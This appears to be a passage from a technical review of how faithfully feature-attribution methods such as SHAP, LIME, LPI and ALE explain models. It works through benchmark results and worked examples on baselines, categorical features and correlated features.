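The two definitions can give very different results for the formula behind the labels. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = x_3 = 0.5$, the three terms contribute 0.5, 0.177 and 0.088, so $x_1$ accounts for 65% of the sum. But the sine curve is flat at $x_1 = 1$, so lowering $x_1$ by one step barely changes the sum. The benchmark's definition, applied to this sum, therefore gives $x_1$ between 1% and 2% of the importance. An explainer that returned the exact contributions would have a similarity of only 0.36. Kernel SHAP's low score is therefore not evidence that it misrepresents the network, although the experiment can't rule that out.

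Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also tested silhouettes of synthetic birds and time series made from their outlines. The true importance of a part of the bird, such as a wing, is the drop in output when that part is removed. On the silhouettes, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had the highest similarity to the true importance, 0.380, and LIME had the lowest, 0.293. On another measure, of how well an explanation separates relevant areas from irrelevant ones, LIME came first with 0.932, while the gradient scored 0.500, no better than chance. On the time series, Kernel SHAP treated up to 1,251 time steps as separate features and scored 0.007 for similarity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the low score to this treatment and the small background set. Another plausible cause is estimation error, because Kernel SHAP had to estimate so many values at once.

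The paper concludes that no method is faithful across all types of data and that none can be expected to be best at every task. A simpler explanation for the tabular results is that this test and Carmichael and Scheirer's defined a feature's true effect differently. Kernel SHAP came first in Carmichael and Scheirer's test, which defined the effect as a contribution, and fifth of six in this one, which used something close to a slope. LIME did badly in both, but its settings differed. Carmichael and Scheirer ran it without bins, so it estimated slopes, which they compared with contributions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had it replace features with zero, which is closer to measuring contributions, and compared the results with slopes.

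## Tests on linear models, naive Bayes and neural networks

A linear model is the simplest kind of additive model, so it should be easy to explain. *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) tested LIME and Kernel SHAP on linear regression and two simple classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes. Both explainers did well on linear regression but often failed on the classifiers. This seems to contradict Carmichael and Scheirer, who found SHAP nearly exact on more complicated models. Baselines explain part of the conflict, and the handling of categorical data seems to explain much of the rest.

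### Reading the true scores off a model

Linear regression predicts $w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j$. Rahnama and colleagues take weight times value, $w_j x_j$, as the true score of feature $j$. Logistic regression uses the same sum for the log-odds, so its true scores have the same form.

Naive Bayes gets to the log-odds another way. The version in this test fits a bell curve to each feature within each class, then compares how likely the observed value is under the two curves. The true score for class $c$ is the logarithm of that ratio:

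$$\log \frac{\mathcal{N}(x_j \mid \mu_{j,c}, \sigma^2_{j,c})}{\mathcal{N}(x_j \mid \mu_{j,\neg c}, \sigma^2_{j,\neg c})}.$$

Here $\mu_{j,c}$ and $\sigma^2_{j,c}$ are the mean and variance of feature $j$ in class $c$, and $\neg c$ is the other class. The log-odds are the sum of the features' scores and a constant that depends on how common each class is. If a feature has mean 2 in one class and 0 in the other, with variance 1 in both, its score for the first class is $2x - 2$. A value of 3 then contributes 4, and a value of 1, halfway between the means, contributes 0. If the variances differ, the score is quadratic in $x$.

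Rahnama and colleagues gave the explainers the log-odds instead of the probability, so all three models were additive on that scale. They also tested local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces a feature's value with that feature's values from other rows and averages the changes in output.

The tests used 20 regression and 20 classification datasets. For each test input, they compared the explainer's ranking of the features with the true ranking, ignoring signs, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if one ranking reverses the other. In *evaluating local explanations with mias*, a summary on the researcher's website, Rahnama counts an average correlation above 0.7 as a pass.

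| Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

On linear regression, LIME and SHAP passed on every dataset, with lowest scores of 0.747 and 0.845 respectively. On logistic regression, LIME's average scores ranged from −0.257 to 0.918 across datasets. Scores also varied widely within datasets, and on census records LIME's correlations for individual people spanned almost the whole range from −1 to 1. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust these explainers in their current form for high-stakes classification.

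The results don't establish which explainer is best on the classifiers. The three explainers differed significantly only on linear regression, and their ranking changed between versions of the work. The preprint, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), used the same 20 classification datasets and ranked LPI first for both classifiers, with averages of 0.550 and 0.629. In the journal version, LIME ranks first on logistic regression and SHAP on naive Bayes.

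### The failure follows the data

Rahnama and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. LIME and SHAP fit linear regressions even when the model is a classifier, and classifiers may have more complex decision boundaries. Neither reason can explain the result for logistic regression, whose log-odds are $w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j$, the same formula as linear regression. All three explainers use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they cannot distinguish the two models.

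Fourteen of the 20 classification datasets contain categorical features, such as occupation, and splitting the averages by type of data shows where the failures are.

| Model and explainer | 6 datasets with only numerical features | 14 datasets with categorical features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, LIME | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression, LPI | 0.71 | 0.03 |
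| Naive Bayes, LIME | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Naive Bayes, SHAP | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Naive Bayes, LPI | 0.68 | −0.13 |

On numerical data, LIME does almost as well on logistic regression as on linear regression. With categorical features, all three explainers produce rankings that are practically unrelated to the true ones.

Some of this comes from a difference in definition. Rahnama and colleagues turned each category into its own column, with 1 for rows in the category and 0 for the rest. If a column has weight 2, its true score is 2 for rows in the category and 0 for the rest. SHAP measures from the average, so if half the rows are in the category, it gives 1 and −1 instead. Most columns are 0 for any given row, so their true scores tie at zero, while SHAP ranks them by weight and frequency.

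But this should lower the correlation without eliminating it. In a separate experiment, Rahnama and colleagues started with 40 synthetic numerical features and made more and more of them categorical. The scores of LIME and SHAP on logistic regression fell only slightly.

LPI's scores on the six numerical datasets are identical to three decimal places in the preprint and the journal version. On the other 14, its average score for logistic regression fell from 0.48 in the preprint to 0.03 in the journal, although the models' accuracy hardly changed. On records of Titanic passengers, the score fell from 0.74 to −0.04. Naive Bayes changed even more, and its accuracy on the insurance dataset dropped from 95% to 7%. Something in the preparation or scoring of the categorical columns must have changed. For instance, if the explanations and the true scores listed their columns in different orders,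 the correlations would average about zero, but the published tables don't show whether this happened. The scores near zero are therefore poor evidence about the explainers.

### How the baseline changes the ranking

Even without categorical features, SHAP can get a bad score for a correct answer. Take the model $x_1 + x_2$, in which both weights are 1, and an input with values 3 and 1. The true scores by Rahnama and colleagues' definition are 3 and 1. If the features average 3 and 0 over the background data, SHAP gives

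$$1 \times (3 - 3) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 \times (1 - 0) = 1.$$

The ranking is reversed, and the correlation is −1. SHAP's values are still correct, because the first feature is at its average and contributes nothing to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

The true scores also depend on how one writes the model. If the first feature is recorded as its difference from 3, the model becomes $3 + (x_1 - 3) + x_2$. The predictions stay the same, but weight times value now gives 0 and 1, which agrees with SHAP. The preprint's justification for its true scores is that they are the only decomposition the model uses. This is true of the formula as stored, but rewriting the formula to take a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius would change the decomposition without changing the predictions.

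*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), which describes a software package for explanations, applies SHAP to a model that sums its four features, using the input (1, 2, 3, 4). With a background of zeros, the SHAP values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With background values spread evenly between 0 and 10, they are about −4, −3, −2 and −1, so ranking by absolute value reverses the order of the features. The toolkit's developers note that choosing zeros as the background requires knowing how the model works, which a user of an opaque model doesn't.

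In a linear model, every feature gets an attribution of zero if the background is centered on the input. For $-2x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 0.5x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* reports values of −2, 1.5 and 0.5 under one baseline and zero for every feature under another. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) compared common baselines on tabular data and also found that the choice can dramatically affect the quality of attributions.

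Sampling the background also adds estimation error. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) drew 100 background samples of 100 rows and 100 of 1,000 rows, and ranked the features with each. The rankings varied more with the smaller samples, mostly among the middle-ranked features, while the most and least important features kept their places. According to an R manual on RDocumentation, Kernel SHAP is exact on additive models only if the background is the full training data.

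### How much the baseline explains

Rahnama and colleagues usually shifted and scaled each numerical feature to have mean 0. A feature's weight times its value then gives its effect relative to the average, so SHAP should get a perfect score on numerical data if its background has the same average. Its score of 0.68 on logistic regression suggests that it used a different reference.

The preprint's experiments with scaling suggest which one. These are the averages for logistic regression on the six numerical datasets when different points of each feature's range become zero:

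| Explainer | Mean at zero | Median at zero | Minimum at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| LPI | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Moving the zero point from the mean to the median raised SHAP's score from 0.67 to 0.93. The largest gains were on datasets of spam emails (0.244 to 0.967) and cancer patients (0.377 to 0.961). This pattern would be expected if SHAP measured from the median row. The official SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference value for larger problems, but Rahnama and colleagues do not report what they used. LIME's score fell because its default bins compare the input with averages over the data, so it does best when zero is at the mean.

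On these six datasets, moving the zero point removed about three quarters of SHAP's shortfall from a perfect score. On the 14 datasets with categorical features, it raised SHAP's average in the preprint from 0.28 to 0.49. In the journal version, SHAP's average over all 20 datasets rose only from 0.212 to 0.298. Baselines can therefore explain most of SHAP's error on numerical data but not on categorical data.

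Rahnama and colleagues left open why scaling affected logistic regression but hardly affected naive Bayes. An answer follows from the formulas, since shifting or stretching a feature does the same to its bell curves and leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. SHAP's averages for naive Bayes under the three kinds of scaling were 0.401, 0.401 and 0.414. Scaling can't remove the difference in baselines. For example, if only one row in ten belongs to the class where the feature averages 2, the score $2x - 2$ averages −1.6 over the data, and SHAP subtracts this average from every contribution.

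The preprint also calls it surprising that LPI could beat explainers designed to produce additive scores. For a purely additive model, replacing $x_j$ with its values from the background rows changes the output by $\bar f_j - f_j(x_j)$ on average, which is the marginal SHAP value with the opposite sign. Since the test ignores signs, LPI and SHAP should get the same score if they use the same background. By this formula, LPI should have been perfect on numerical features with mean 0, but it scored 0.71, so the experiment must have departed from the formula somewhere. Averaging the absolute changes could produce such a result, because that average is above zero even for a feature at its mean.

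### Sample size and the choice of measure

The effect of the number of samples is consistent with the algebra for linear regression. SHAP's score stayed constant as the number grew, while LIME's improved on three of the datasets tested. On the classifiers, both scores generally rose up to 5,000 samples, the number Rahnama and colleagues chose for their main results. At 7,000, they dropped sharply on the loan and donor datasets.

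Estimation error does not usually behave like that. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that more samples can enlarge the neighborhood around an input, turning a local explanation into a global one. This can't explain the result for logistic regression, because its log-odds have the same slopes everywhere.

Even on linear regression, whether an explainer passes depends on the measure of similarity. LIME's cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) was 0.05 and SHAP's was 0.075, so neither would pass by that measure. LPI's was −0.342, which is possible only if the calculation kept the signs. An explanation can rank the features well by size and still have a low cosine similarity if many of its signs are wrong, but SHAP should get the signs right on a linear model with centered features. The paper doesn't explain the low scores, so the pass on linear regression applies only to rankings.

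Rahnama and colleagues prefer rankings because rankings ignore the absolute values of the scores and allow comparison of additive explainers with non-additive ones such as LPI. Those are good reasons, but their example doesn't show that cosine and Euclidean similarity mislead. For true scores of 0.32, 0.20 and 0.42, they compare explanations of (0.21, 0.10, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.30, 0.12), and write that the second scores better on both measures. In fact the first scores better on both, with a cosine of 0.99 against 0.81 and a smaller Euclidean distance, and it also ranks the features correctly.

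### A test on neural ranking models

*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, by Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues, extended the approach to neural networks that rank search results. As in a neural additive model, each feature of a document gets its own sub-score, and the sum determines the document's rank. The researchers used the sub-scores as the ground truth.

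They trained it on 100 features from a public Yahoo dataset and explained the documents ranked second and tenth for 20 queries. One of their measures compares the explainer's top features with the true top features at every list length and adds up the overlaps. The table gives the results with 5,000 samples, and higher scores are better.

| Explainer | Documents ranked 2nd | Documents ranked 10th |
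|---|---|---|
| LIME, samples spread evenly over each feature's range | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| LIME, samples near the document | 2.44 | 2.31 |
| SHAP | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| LIME, standard software | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Random scores | 1.93 | 1.93 |

SHAP did about as well as random scores on a type of model where it should return the exact centered contributions. Its scores were the same at 500 samples as at 5,000, so estimation error from sampling subsets is unlikely to explain the poor result.

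Offsets are a better candidate, because the researchers did not center the sub-scores. Adding 5 to one feature's sub-score for every document leaves the order of the documents unchanged, so training on that order does not favor one constant over another. A feature with a large constant would be at the top of the true list even if it never affected the ranking, and SHAP would correctly give it zero. Nine of the ten features that most often appear at the top of the true lists are the same for documents ranked second and tenth, which fits this explanation, but a few dominant features could have the same effect.

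SHAP's lists don't look random. Of its ten most frequent top features for second-ranked documents, six also appear on standard LIME's list, where chance would produce about one, and none appears on the true list. But the version of LIME that samples near the document shares six features with the true list, so constants may not be the whole explanation. Centering the sub-scores over SHAP's background data and repeating the comparison would settle the question.

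### Features inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP scores with the measured effects of changing features inside a neural network. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder that rewrote the model's internal activity as a list of 32,768 features, most of them zero for any given text.

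Xie and Al-Moubayed used these features to train two small models, called probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The logistic regression was right about 76% of the time, and the neural network, with 32 hidden units, about 74%. They used SHAP to explain the probes' outputs. To measure each feature's effect, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" changed.

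The main comparison covers 116 features that were active reasonably often. It averages SHAP values over 2,000 sentences and compares them with the features' effects using two rank correlations. One ignores signs and measures whether features with large scores have large effects, and the other measures whether the scores predict the direction of the effects. Asterisks mark the correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

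| Probe and score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear probe, weight alone | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural probe, Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |

SHAP attributions were weakly related to the size of the effects and unrelated to their direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed on the neural probe, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. They warn that agreement between methods is not evidence that a feature has the effect the methods attribute to it.

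This result is weak evidence about whether SHAP explains the probes faithfully. The software computes exact SHAP values for the linear probe, so they describe that probe without error. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately measured the effects on GPT-2's own output, and the probe may rely on features that GPT-2 hardly uses when choosing between the two words. The experiment therefore tests how well the probe stands in for GPT-2 as much as it tests SHAP.

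The averaging is a more serious problem. For the linear probe, the average SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,\bigl(\bar x_j^{\text{evaluation}} - \bar x_j^{\text{background}}\bigr),$$

the weight times the difference between the feature's averages in two samples. Both samples are random draws from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly noise, especially as the background had only 100 rows. Its sign is close to a coin toss. This would account for SHAP's failure on direction while the weight alone, which is the probe's slope, reached 0.410. The weight is also the better match for this intervention, because increasing a feature tests a slope. The size of $\Phi_j$ still carries some information, since features with large weights and variable activity produce larger noise.

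SHAP values for individual sentences don't have this problem and did better on direction. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off active features one at a time in 100 sentences, these values had correlations with direction of 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural probe, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged values. The advantage is small, and it is over averaged values whose signs are largely accidental.

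Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways that should change the sentiment. When they added a short clause, such as "it was" followed by a sentiment word, SHAP scored a changed feature above an unchanged one in 79% of comparisons. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, this fell to 52%, barely better than chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The averaged scores, which are the same for every sentence, also reached 79% for insertions, so SHAP may have identified features that generally matter to the probe without detecting what changed in a particular sentence.

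### From simple models to complex ones

Rahnama and colleagues argue that an explainer that is inaccurate on simple models is very unlikely to be accurate on complex ones, and Carmichael and Scheirer reason the same way. This is the main reason for running these tests, since hardly anyone needs an explainer to understand a linear regression.

A low score doesn't always mean that the explainer got something wrong. For SHAP on numerical data, it mostly doesn't, because the score rose from 0.67 to 0.93 when only the baseline changed. According to Rahnama's summary, true scores taken from the model avoid the "blame problem", in which a tester blames the explainer for a fault in the model. But a tester can still blame the explainer for using a different baseline. A low score is more likely to indicate an error when MAPLE leaves out a feature that the model uses, or when LIME reports the slope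 at the wrong place.

The error also has to persist when the model changes, and whether it does depends on its cause. An explainer that mishandles categorical columns will mishandle them for any model trained on the same data. A kernel that is too wide distorts explanations of nonlinear models but not linear ones, so a test on linear models would understate the problem. Using a larger background sample removes an error caused by a small one, whatever the model.

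The final assumption is that complex models are harder to explain. This is sound as a claim about guarantees, because a neural network can compute a linear function, so an explainer that is wrong about some linear functions is wrong about some neural networks. It is less certain as a prediction about a particular network. In Carmichael and Scheirer's test, LIME came much closer to the true effects of a neural network for house prices than to those of a GAM for the same data, probably because the network's curves were straighter.

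Other evidence suggests that explainers usually do worse on more complex models. On the six numerical datasets, LIME averaged 0.84 for logistic regression and 0.60 for naive Bayes, whose effects can be curved, while SHAP averaged 0.68 and 0.50. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions could be used to answer questions about a model's behavior near an input, using five tabular datasets and several image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, but the questions were generally easier to answer on the tabular data. They conjecture that this is because models trained on tables can be quite simple.

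A bad score alone therefore doesn't justify "very unlikely". The argument is stronger if the tester first matches the baseline and the quantity to what the explainer measures. If the explainer still fails, anyone using it on an opaque model with the same settings needs a specific reason to expect the error to disappear. Rahnama and colleagues acknowledge that an explainer that passes may still fail on an opaque model. For example, SHAP can be exact on every linear model and still give the same two numbers for $3ab$ and $3a + 1.5b$.

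## Experiments with correlated features

Correlation between features causes three problems for explanations. An explainer may move credit from a feature the model uses to one that merely correlates with it. It may also run the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. Training may pick arbitrarily among features that carry the same information, so two equally good models have different explanations even if the explainer is correct.

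### How credit moves to an unused feature

Take the model $F = a$ and a second feature, $b$, that the model does not use. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is $a = b = 1$. The output is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so the SHAP values must add up to 1. The two versions of SHAP differ in only one entry of the value function:

| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional |
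|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When only $b$ is known, marginal SHAP fills in $a$ from the whole dataset, where it averages 0. Conditional SHAP fills it in from inputs with $b = 1$, where it averages 0.8. Conditional SHAP therefore gives

$$\phi_a = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_b = \tfrac12(0.8-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.4,$$

while marginal SHAP gives 1 and 0. Neither result contains any estimation error.

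If the user leaves $b$ out of the explanation, conditional SHAP gives $a$ the full 1. The value for $a$ depends on whether the explanation includes a feature that the model ignores. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records of 25,535 people. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index zero. Conditional SHAP gave it credit, and the other four features had less importance than in an explanation that listed only those four.

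When the model uses both features, conditional SHAP brings their attributions closer together. For $2a + 3b$ at the same input, marginal SHAP gives 2 and 3, and conditional SHAP gives 2.4 and 2.6. In a simulation with similar coefficients, Chen and colleagues also found that conditional SHAP estimates needed more samples to converge as the correlation rose.

### The dispute over which version is right

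Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version with a causal argument. They distinguish the properties of an object in the world from the numbers entered into a program. Only the entered numbers cause the program's output, however the properties are related. To learn what one entry does, you set it and let the others vary as they usually do, which gives the marginal value function. Changing the entry for $b$ never changes the output of $F = a$, so $b$ should get zero. They argue that what Kernel SHAP presented as an approximation is the correct definition, and that it was a mistake to try to replace it with a better estimate of the conditional expectation.

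*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) introduced the methods in SHAPR. Aas and colleagues start from Lundberg and Lee's original, conditional definition of SHAP values and treat Kernel SHAP's assumption that features are independent as an error to correct. They warn that without the correction, explanations can be very wrong, even for a linear model.

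*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives a different reason to prefer conditional SHAP. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are always equal. The models $F = a$ and $F = b$ then make the same prediction for every real input, but marginal SHAP gives all the credit to $a$ in the first model and to $b$ in the second, while conditional SHAP splits the credit equally in both.

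This matters when someone wants to hide what a model does. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, yet marginal SHAP gave sex a value of zero. Conditional SHAP explained both networks similarly. The zero correctly shows that the new network doesn't respond directly to sex, but it would mislead an auditor who took it as evidence of equal treatment.

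Chen and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the original SHAP paper, think the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose, because marginal SHAP is true to the model and conditional SHAP is true to the data. This seems right, and it settles the narrower question of faithfulness. The model $F = a$ does not use $b$, so a value of 0.4 for $b$ is not faithful to it. The 0.4 measures how much $b$ reveals about the prediction. Frye and colleagues show that for a perfect classifier, the conditional value function becomes the probability of the label given the kept features. They checked the link between conditional SHAP and information by training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. Shapley values based on those forests' accuracy agreed with conditional SHAP for a single forest.

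*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position. It measures how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature in the world and the change spread to whatever that feature causes. For $F = a$, the values depend on why the features correlate. If $a$ causes $b$, or something else causes both, changing $b$ doesn't affect $a$, so the values are 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. If $b$ causes $a$, they are 0.6 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$, and all of $b$'s share is an indirect effect through $a$. People often want to know the effect of such an intervention, but to calculate it the user must know the causal structure, which can't be learned from the model.

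### Experiments that assume their answer

Aas and colleagues tested several ways to estimate conditional SHAP. The simplest treats the features as jointly normal and draws the missing ones from their distribution given the kept ones. A copula method preserves each feature's actual distribution and uses the normal model only for the dependence between features. An empirical method gives more weight to training rows whose kept features resemble the input's. It works well when few features are kept, but similar rows are hard to find when many are kept, so a combined method uses it for up to three kept features and the normal model for more than three.

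In their tests with three normally distributed features, Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but all the new methods beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The hardest test had ten features with skewed distributions and a boosted-tree model trained on a sum of step functions. The table shows the average absolute error per SHAP value.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP (marginal) | 1.182 |
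| Tree SHAP | 1.181 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Normal | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical and normal combined | 0.199 |

The "true" values in this test are exact conditional SHAP values. Kernel SHAP's error of 1.182 therefore comes mostly from using a different definition. The four new methods try to compute conditional SHAP values, so their errors are estimation errors. Tree SHAP is a fast version for tree models that supposedly accounted for some dependence, but its error shows that its values were not close to conditional SHAP values. Frye and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

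Janzing and colleagues ran nearly the reverse of this experiment. They used linear models and took each coefficient times the feature's deviation from its average, $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, as the truth. They compared SHAP with SHAPR on simulated normal data and on smartphone motion data. For the motion data, they picked four features at random and predicted one from the other three, repeating this 1,000 times. SHAP came closer to the truth, as it was bound to, because marginal SHAP returns exactly this formula for a linear model. For $F = a$, each version of SHAP has an average error of 0.4 if the other one is taken as the truth. Neither experiment can show which definition is right, but both show how much the answers can differ.

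Chen and colleagues tried to compare marginal and conditional SHAP by their usefulness. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with marginal SHAP's ranking. This again follows from the algebra, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model subtracts exactly its marginal SHAP value from the output. The result does show that marginal SHAP better suits someone who can change one entry at a time. In a second test, they used both versions to look for the features that truly drive an outcome. Conditional SHAP recovered more of these from a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few of its features, while marginal SHAP did better when the model spread its weights over correlated features.

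Frye and colleagues tested SHAP on outlier detection. Each of 20 features was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the data, the first five features were instead noisy readings of the opposite value. A model called an isolation forest detected these outliers perfectly, and they counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the five largest SHAP values. Marginal SHAP was wrong in a quarter of cases when noise was lowest and in two-thirds when it was highest. Conditional SHAP was wrong far less often.

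This comes closer to an independent test, but the ground truth is the reason the data point is unusual, and the forest may also have used other features. The more telling result is that marginal SHAP often created new outliers when it combined parts of the input with parts of other rows, and the forest's outputs for these looked nothing like its outputs for real data.

### Inputs that never occur

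Inputs of this kind can distort an explanation even when everyone agrees on which feature deserves the credit. Consider

$$F = a + 10(a-b)^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ each have mean 0 and variance 1 as before but typically differ by only about 0.05. On real inputs, the second term averages 0.025, so the output is practically $a$. Partial dependence on $b$ pairs each value $v$ with every $a$ in the data, which gives

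$$\mathrm{PD}_b(v) = 10(1 + v^2).$$

The curve rises from 10 at $v = 0$ to 50 at $v = 2$, while the model's output for a real input with $b = 2$ is about 2. The curve averages the formula accurately, but most of the inputs it averages over never occur. In a trained model, the 10 itself might be arbitrary, because the data barely constrain the output when $a$ and $b$ are far apart.

Odd combinations of feature values do no harm when the model is purely additive. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives a related result for permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much the model's error grows. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected importance is $2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$, which depends on the feature's coefficient and spread but not on its correlations. Flexible models lack this guarantee,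 and the paper concludes that measuring importance takes at least one more model, such as one trained without the feature. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also attribute the problem to extrapolation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, and propose replacing free shuffling with methods that account for the dependence between features.

Marginal SHAP evaluates the model on the same unrealistic inputs but happens to give nearly correct attributions in this example. At $a = b = 2$, fixing only $a$ gives an average output of 52, and fixing only $b$ gives 50. These large values cancel, leaving attributions of 1.99 for $a$ and −0.01 for $b$. The cancellation depends on the symmetry of $(a-b)^2$. If the second term applies only when $b$ is larger than $a$, so that the model is $a + 10\max(b-a,0)^2$, marginal SHAP gives −23 to $a$ and 25 to $b$, even though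 the output is still 2 and the model is still practically $a$ on real data.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) as a replacement for partial dependence when features correlate. The final version, written with Jingyu Zhu, appeared in 2020. The method divides the range of a feature into intervals. For each row in an interval, it moves the feature to the interval's upper edge and then to its lower edge, keeps the row's other values, and records the difference in output. It averages these differences within each interval and adds the averages up along the range:

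$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(z_k) = \sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_m} \sum_{i \in \text{interval } m} \bigl[F(z_m, \mathbf{x}_{i,\setminus j}) - F(z_{m-1}, \mathbf{x}_{i,\setminus j})\bigr] - \text{constant}.$$

Here $z_m$ is the upper edge of interval $m$, $n_m$ is the number of rows in it, and the constant makes the curve average zero over the data.

Each row moves only a short distance, so the inputs stay close to real ones. Taking differences also avoids attributing the effect of $a$ to $b$, which would happen if one averaged the outputs of rows with similar $b$. For $a + 10(a-b)^2$ and narrow intervals, the ALE curve for $a$ is nearly a straight line with slope 1, and the curve for $b$ is nearly flat. For an additive model, ALE recovers each effect up to a constant, as partial dependence does.

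Apley's claim that ALE plots do not require extrapolation holds only if the intervals are narrow compared with how far apart the features' values can be. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which uses ALE to plot the effects in a rule-based prediction method, divides each feature into 20 intervals with equal numbers of rows. With normally distributed data, the outermost intervals are wide. If the largest value of $b$ in the example is 3, the last interval runs from 1.64 to 3, and the ALE curve for $b$ rises by about 8 within it. The same happens at the low end, so a reader would see a flat curve that rises sharply at both extremes, and both rises would be artifacts. Borgonovo and colleagues include a restricted design for ALE among their proposals.

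ALE curves can also mislead when correlated features interact. For $3ab$ with a correlation of 0.8, the ALE curve for $b$ is $1.2(b^2 - 1)$, because rows with a high $b$ tend to have a high $a$ and so a steeper slope. The curve combines slopes from different rows, so it is a parabola even though the output is a straight line in $b$ for any fixed $a$.

### Using only real inputs

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, want explainers to avoid artificial inputs entirely. They define a valid attribution as one built from an unmodified dataset, which rules out LIME and the usual implementations of SHAP. Their method, DFAX, scores each feature of an input separately. It estimates how common the feature's value is among data points that the model puts in the same class as the input, then subtracts how common it is among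 the rest.

DFAX can give a lot of credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" whenever $a$ is above 0, and $b$ again has a correlation of 0.8 with $a$. At $a = b = 1$, the DFAX scores computed from the exact densities are 0.48 for $a$ and 0.40 for $b$. Like conditional SHAP, DFAX describes how features are associated with predictions. Anyone who wants to know which features the model uses is trying to understand the model over the entire input space, which Li and Ting consider a separate goal with limited practical use.

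No method can fully avoid this trade-off. If $a$ and $b$ are always equal in real data, the models $F = a$ and $F = b$ give the same output on every real input, so an explainer that uses only those outputs can't tell them apart. It would have to test the models on an input where $a$ and $b$ differ.

LIME samples each feature independently, so it gives practically no credit to a feature $b$ that the model doesn't use, however strongly $b$ is correlated with $a$. But its linear fit may mostly describe the model's behavior on unrealistic inputs. MAPLE uses only real rows, so if $b$ is nearly a copy of $a$, it may keep only the unused $b$ and give it a coefficient close to 1.

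The table shows how the explainers handle $a + 10(a-b)^2$ at $a = b = 2$, where the output is 2.

| Explainer | $a$ | $b$ | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, centered | 32 | 30 | Contribution |
| ALE, narrow intervals | About 2 | About 0 | Contribution |
| Marginal SHAP | 1.99 | −0.01 | Contribution |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.99 | 0.99 | Contribution |
| LIME, quartile bins, very wide kernel | 13.1 | 11.4 | Difference between bins |
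| LIME without bins, samples around the input | 1 | 0 | Slope |
| MAPLE, if it keeps both features | About 1 | About 0 | Slope |

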